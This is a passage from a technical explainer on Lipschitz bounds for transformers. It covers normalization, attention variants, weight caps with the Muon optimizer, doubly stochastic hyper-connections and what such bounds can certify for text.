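where the mean and variance are taken over the token's own entries, training adjusts γ and β, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. However large the token was, the result has a limited size that depends only on γ and β.

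The division creates a new problem when a token's entries are nearly equal. Without ε, layer normalization turns the token (t, −t), whose standard deviation is t, into (1, −1), and turns (−t, t) into (−1, 1). The inputs are 2.83 · t apart and the outputs are 2.83 apart, so the distance grows by a factor of 1/t. This factor is 1,000 for t = 0.001 and has no upper limit as t approaches zero.

Emadi proves that with a positive ε the gain is at most the largest |γ| divided by √ε, which is 1,000 when ε = 10⁻⁶ and γ = 1. Kim and colleagues had already proved a looser bound, with the same dependence on ε, for distance measured by the largest coordinate difference.

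Batch normalization, the usual choice in convolutional networks, does not have this problem at test time, when it uses averages saved from training instead of the current batch's statistics. It then multiplies each value by one fixed number and adds another. The multiplier may be large, but we can calculate it from the trained network and include it in the product bound.

Layer normalization does have one useful consequence. If it comes before attention, as in most current transformers, and ε is positive, then the complete network has a global bound after all. Emadi proves that each block has a Lipschitz constant of at most

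(1 + N · A) · (1 + N · F),

where N is the bound for normalization, A the bound for attention on inputs of normalized size, and F the bound for the feed-forward part. Each factor is the 1 + K rule for one skip connection.

Dot-product attention has no global bound, but a transformer built around it can have one, though it is far too large to certify anything. For a transformer with the shape of the smallest GPT-2 (12 blocks, 768 values per token and 12 heads), if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of 1, F is 1, γ is 1, β is 0 and ε is 10⁻⁶, then A is 2,316 and N is 1,000. One block then has a bound of about 2.3 billion, and all twelve together have a bound of about 10¹¹².

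### Replacing the parts

Kim and colleagues gave attention a Lipschitz bound by replacing the dot product with a distance. In their L2 attention, the score is −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖²/√d, so tokens whose keys are far from the query get almost no weight. In the three-token example with s = 10, the two outer tokens each get a weight of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, and the slope at x = 0 is 1 instead of 67.

L2 attention is Lipschitz only if queries and keys share one matrix. The proven bound then grows as log n for largest-coordinate distance and as √n · log n for Euclidean distance.

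Kim and colleagues tested how these changes affect performance by training models to predict the next character of a text. Switching from dot products to distances made almost no difference, and sharing the matrix made predictions slightly worse. Dividing the attention by its own bound, which makes the residual block invertible, made them worse still at equal depth, though extra layers closed most of the gap. The Lipschitz versions were also easier to train. With a fixed learning rate, the ordinary transformer failed to train beyond 10 layers, while both Lipschitz versions trained with 18, the most that fitted on one processor. The best test losses were similar, at 1.017 for the ordinary transformer, 1.008 for L2 attention and 1.029 for the invertible version (lower is better).

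*LipsFormer* (2023), a transformer for images, replaces more of the block. Its attention scores are cosine similarities, which depend on the angle between two vectors but not on their lengths. Its normalization subtracts the mean and leaves out the division. Each branch gets a small weight before the addition. With N branches, a weight of 1/N and a constant of at most κ for every branch, the whole network has a bound of

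(1 + κ/N)ᴺ ≤ e^κ.

This is useful only if κ is small. For κ = 2 the limit is 7.4, but for κ = 100 it is about 10⁴³. *LipsFormer* does not cap the weight matrices during training, so κ can grow. Computing a cosine also requires dividing by a vector's length, so ε is needed again.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, noticed that the official LipsFormer code sets ε to 0, which may leave it without any finite bound. They used ε = 10⁻⁶ in their own version, and with their settings the largest of the three terms in the attention bound is 390 million times the norm of the key matrix. The total bound for a trained language model of this design was about 10¹³⁰.

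The third repair keeps the dot product but limits the sizes of the vectors. If a query and a key each have an RMS of at most 1, their dot product lies between −d and d, so dividing by d instead of √d keeps every score between −1 and 1. Large, Liu and others proved in 2024 that if the values also have an RMS of at most 1, this kind of attention is 1-Lipschitz, measured by the token whose vector changes most.

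These limits also make attention much less selective. When scores lie between −1 and 1, one token can get at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another, so a single token among 1,000 can get at most about 0.7% of the total. With d = 64 and the usual scaling, scores can range from −8 to 8, and the ratio can reach nearly 9 million.

### Capping the weights during training

Newhouse and colleagues combined this scaling with averaged skip connections and removed layer normalization. Their network then needs caps on its weight matrices to obtain a bound and keep training stable.

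They found that the choice of optimizer mattered. Most transformers are trained with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight but does not limit the spectral norm of the whole update. A newer optimizer, Muon, adjusts each update so that all its singular values are close to 1, then multiplies it by the learning rate η. One step can therefore raise a matrix's spectral norm by at most about η.

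With that guarantee, even ordinary weight decay becomes a strict cap. Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, so the largest norm w that can persist satisfies

w · (1 − λη) + η = w,

which gives w = 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a matrix that starts below norm 10 can never exceed it.

Newhouse and colleagues compared seven ways of limiting the norm. Two of the best were:

- Spectral normalization, which shrinks the small singular values along with the largest.
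- The spectral soft cap, a new method, replaces each singular value s first with s − αs³ and then the result r with r + αr³. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 becomes 0.973, while 0.2 changes by less than a hundredth of a percent. The program chooses α at each step to be just large enough to cancel the growth that Muon could have caused.

In about 2,400 training runs on small image and text models, Muon consistently reached both a lower loss and a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW. Of two CIFAR-10 networks with 45% accuracy, the one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a bound of 15.2 and was more robust to adversarial examples, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8.

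### How to compute the bound

Attention's bound depends on the size of its inputs, so Newhouse and colleagues go through the network twice.

1. The first pass bounds the size of the tokens after each block. Embeddings start with an RMS of at most 1. A feed-forward part can multiply the size by at most the norms of its two matrices, and attention by at most the norms of its value and output matrices, because averaging values cannot make them larger.
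2. The second pass bounds the Lipschitz constant. If the network has a bound of L before a branch with constant K, and the branch has weight α, the new bound is (1 − α) · L + α · L · K. For a feed-forward part, K is again the product of the two norms. (The activation is GELU divided by 1.1289, its steepest slope.) For attention, K includes the factor max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)), with the sizes taken from the first pass.

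All norms here are rescaled to match RMS distance. Training can also overshoot the caps. Spectral normalization used only two rounds of its estimate per step, and the weights exceeded the cap by about 10%. A bound computed from the cap instead of the actual norms would be too low, an error that power iteration can also cause in image certifiers.

### From Shakespeare to internet text

The method worked well at small scale. A transformer with two million parameters and three blocks, trained on Shakespeare's plays, had a bound below 2 and predicted 60% of the characters in held-out text correctly. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a well-known public baseline that was larger and trained for longer but may not have been carefully tuned. Allowing a bound of about 6 lowered the loss to 1.20.

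Newhouse and colleagues next trained 145-million-parameter models on web pages. They started from a recipe that volunteers had tuned to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible, so the baseline was strong. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

| Model | Cap on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
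| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Capped, spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Capped, soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Capped, spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer design | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |

Enforcing a bound of 10 reduced accuracy by almost half. Part of the loss probably arises because a cap of 1 keeps all attention scores between −1 and 1, which prevents attention from concentrating on a few tokens. Raising the cap to 16 recovered the lost accuracy, but it required four times as much training data and gave a bound with 265 digits.

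The caps did stabilize training. The same architecture without them diverged, while the capped networks trained without layer normalization or the other usual safeguards. The table doesn't show whether the caps would also stabilize training in much larger models.

### Why averaging did not stop the growth

Averaged skip connections keep a network's bound below e^(K−1) at any depth, but only if K is the same in every block, and in these transformers K grows with depth.

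With the cap of 16, a rough calculation puts the limit on a token's size at around 10¹⁸ before the last of the twelve attention layers. The network has 24 branches, each with a weight of 1/24. A feed-forward branch can multiply a token's size by 16 · 16/1.1289 ≈ 227, and an attention branch by 16 · 16/3 ≈ 85 (the design divides attention's output by 3). Averaging with the skip connection reduces these factors to about 10.4 and 4.5. Each block has one branch of each kind, so the limit grows about 47-fold per block.

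Attention's Lipschitz constant grows with the square of that size, so the last attention layer alone contributes a factor of more than 10³⁶. Layer normalization would have reset the size before every layer, but the bound would then have to include its gain of up to 1/√ε. With a cap of 1, the size never grows and averaging works as intended.

The bound would be large even if the inputs did not grow. Each feed-forward branch has a constant of 16 · 16 = 256 at every depth, and 24 of these branches alone would give a bound of more than 10²⁵. Averaging keeps a long product small only when each branch has a constant close to 1.

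### What small activations reveal

The largest activation in the network with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ was 160 over 393,000 tokens. The worst-case calculation allows activations of around 10¹⁸ or more, so the network stayed far below the worst case on this text. Newhouse and colleagues say this suggests their Lipschitz bounds may be loose, which is very plausible.

But an activation can stay small and still change steeply with the input. For example, sin(1000x) never exceeds 1, but its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. In the three-token example, too, the output never exceeds the largest token, however steeply it climbs. Ordinary text may also miss the inputs where a network is steepest, as Castin and colleagues' constructed sequences show. Measuring slopes directly, and searching for steep ones, would better show how loose the bound is.

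The comparison with 148,480 is even less informative about the bound, because the baseline's activation function squares its values, which inflates the largest ones, while the capped networks use a different function. A second baseline without squaring would be a fairer comparison for low-precision hardware, where small activations are useful in themselves.

### Mixing several skip paths

Designers of large language models also limit the norms on the skip path, but they do it to keep training stable rather than to certify predictions. Hyper-connections, introduced in 2024, replace the single skip path with several parallel streams, typically four. At each layer, a small matrix mixes the streams, and the branch reads from them and writes back to them.

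Without limits on the mixing matrices, their product over many layers can explode. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 27-billion-parameter model, the product could amplify a signal about 3,000-fold, and the training loss suddenly rose after about 12,000 steps.

The Chinese company DeepSeek solves this by forcing each mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, which means that no entry is negative and every row and column adds up to 1. Such a matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices. Permutations preserve a vector's length, so their weighted average cannot increase it, and the spectral norm is at most 1. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the limit holds at any depth. *cmHC* (2026), which builds on this design, gives the same reason for its stability.

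To get such a matrix, the program exponentiates the entries to make them positive, then alternately rescales the columns and rows to sum to 1. It stops after 20 rounds, so some sums still differ slightly from 1, and the largest amplification over all layers was about 1.6 instead of 1. Training took 6.7% longer. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, the model scored 51.0, compared with 48.9 for unconstrained hyper-connections and 43.8 for an ordinary skip connection. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's V4 models use the method.

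This does not give the network a useful Lipschitz bound, for two reasons. First, the guarantee compares signals that pass through the same matrix, but the model computes its mixing matrices from the input. Suppose two nearly identical inputs produce streams close to (10, −10). If one passes through the identity and the other through a matrix that exchanges 10% of the streams, the results are about (10, −10) and (8, −8), which are 2.8 apart. Second, the branches contain ordinary attention with no caps. Even with a fixed matrix, the skip path has constant 1, as in a plain residual block, so the 1 + K rule still applies.

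### Attention as a step downhill

For image networks, a residual block can be 1-Lipschitz without averaging if its branch is a step downhill on a convex function. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, extended this idea to attention. Their layer moves a token x to

x − η · (weighted average of Ay over the tokens y in the context),

where the softmax weights come from the scores x · Ay. The same matrix A produces both scores and values, which makes the weighted average the gradient of

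log(average of e^(x · Ay)).

This function is convex in x. Its gradient can change quickly if the vectors Ay are long, so the step size η must be small. If every Ay has length at most r, the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x for any η up to 2/r².

In the three-token setting, with the context fixed at 0, s and −s and A = 1, the attention term has a slope of 2s²/3 at x = 0. This slope grows with s, which is why ordinary attention is unbounded. Here the largest permitted step is 2/s², which cancels the growth, so the layer's slope is 1 − (2/s²)(2s²/3) = −1/3 for every s.

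The drawback is that each layer requires a bound on the size of its inputs, which depends on the layers before it. The Lipschitz bound of 1 also holds only when the context stays fixed. In a normal transformer, every token is part of the context for the others, so changing a token also changes the context. Furuya and colleagues prove that the output is Lipschitz in the context as well, measured by the Wasserstein distance between the two collections of tokens, but the constant may exceed 1 and depends on the region and the number of layers.

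Their main theorem is that transformers of this kind can approximate any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the token and C-Lipschitz in the context, on a closed and bounded region, regardless of the number of tokens. The proof again uses the restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem. As in the first theorem of Murari and colleagues for residual networks, the first and last linear maps have no norm limits, so the theorem does not show how to train a network with a certificate.

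Lipschitz transformers also lag behind convolutional networks in practice. Several groups have built vision transformers with Lipschitz control for certified robustness, but as of October 2026 Brau and colleagues knew of none certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification.

### What a bound means for text

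Certificates for text face a further difficulty because text is a sequence of discrete tokens and cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a finite set of possible inputs is automatically bounded, so attention's lack of a global bound matters little in practice. For a fixed length and vocabulary, the ratio of output change to embedding change always has a maximum, though it may be enormous.

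*Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) bounds the model from embeddings to output by multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, using the 1 + K rule at each skip connection and a limit on the size of attention's input. If a word's score is the dot product of the final vector with that word's embedding, the last step multiplies the bound by the length of the longest embedding.

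Such a bound protects a text against rewording only if the certified radius reaches at least one other token, because otherwise the radius contains only the original text. Newhouse and colleagues' model with a bound of 10 falls far short of this. It chooses among about 50,000 tokens, and an RMS change of 1 in that many scores is a Euclidean change of about 224. The gap between two scores can therefore change by up to √2 · 224 · 10 ≈ 3,170 per unit of RMS change in the embeddings. Even a margin of 10, which makes the top token 22,000 times as likely as the next most likely one, certifies an RMS radius of only 0.003, while two embeddings with an RMS of 1 that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 apart.

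Even a larger radius would not match what people mean by a small change. Words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings because they appear in similar sentences, while a misspelling may produce entirely different tokens. Inserting one word at the start of a 100-token text also shifts every later token by one position. If neighboring embeddings are about equally far apart, this changes the input by ten times the Euclidean distance of replacing a single word.

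Edit distance avoids this by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. If a Lipschitz bound shows that one edit changes the gap between the top two scores by at most K, a gap of m guarantees that the prediction stays the same under any number of edits below m/K. With K = 0.3 and a gap of 1, the guarantee covers up to three edits anywhere in the text. An embedding bound can give K for replacements, but insertions and deletions also shift the text after them, so they need a separate bound on how much that shift changes the network's output.
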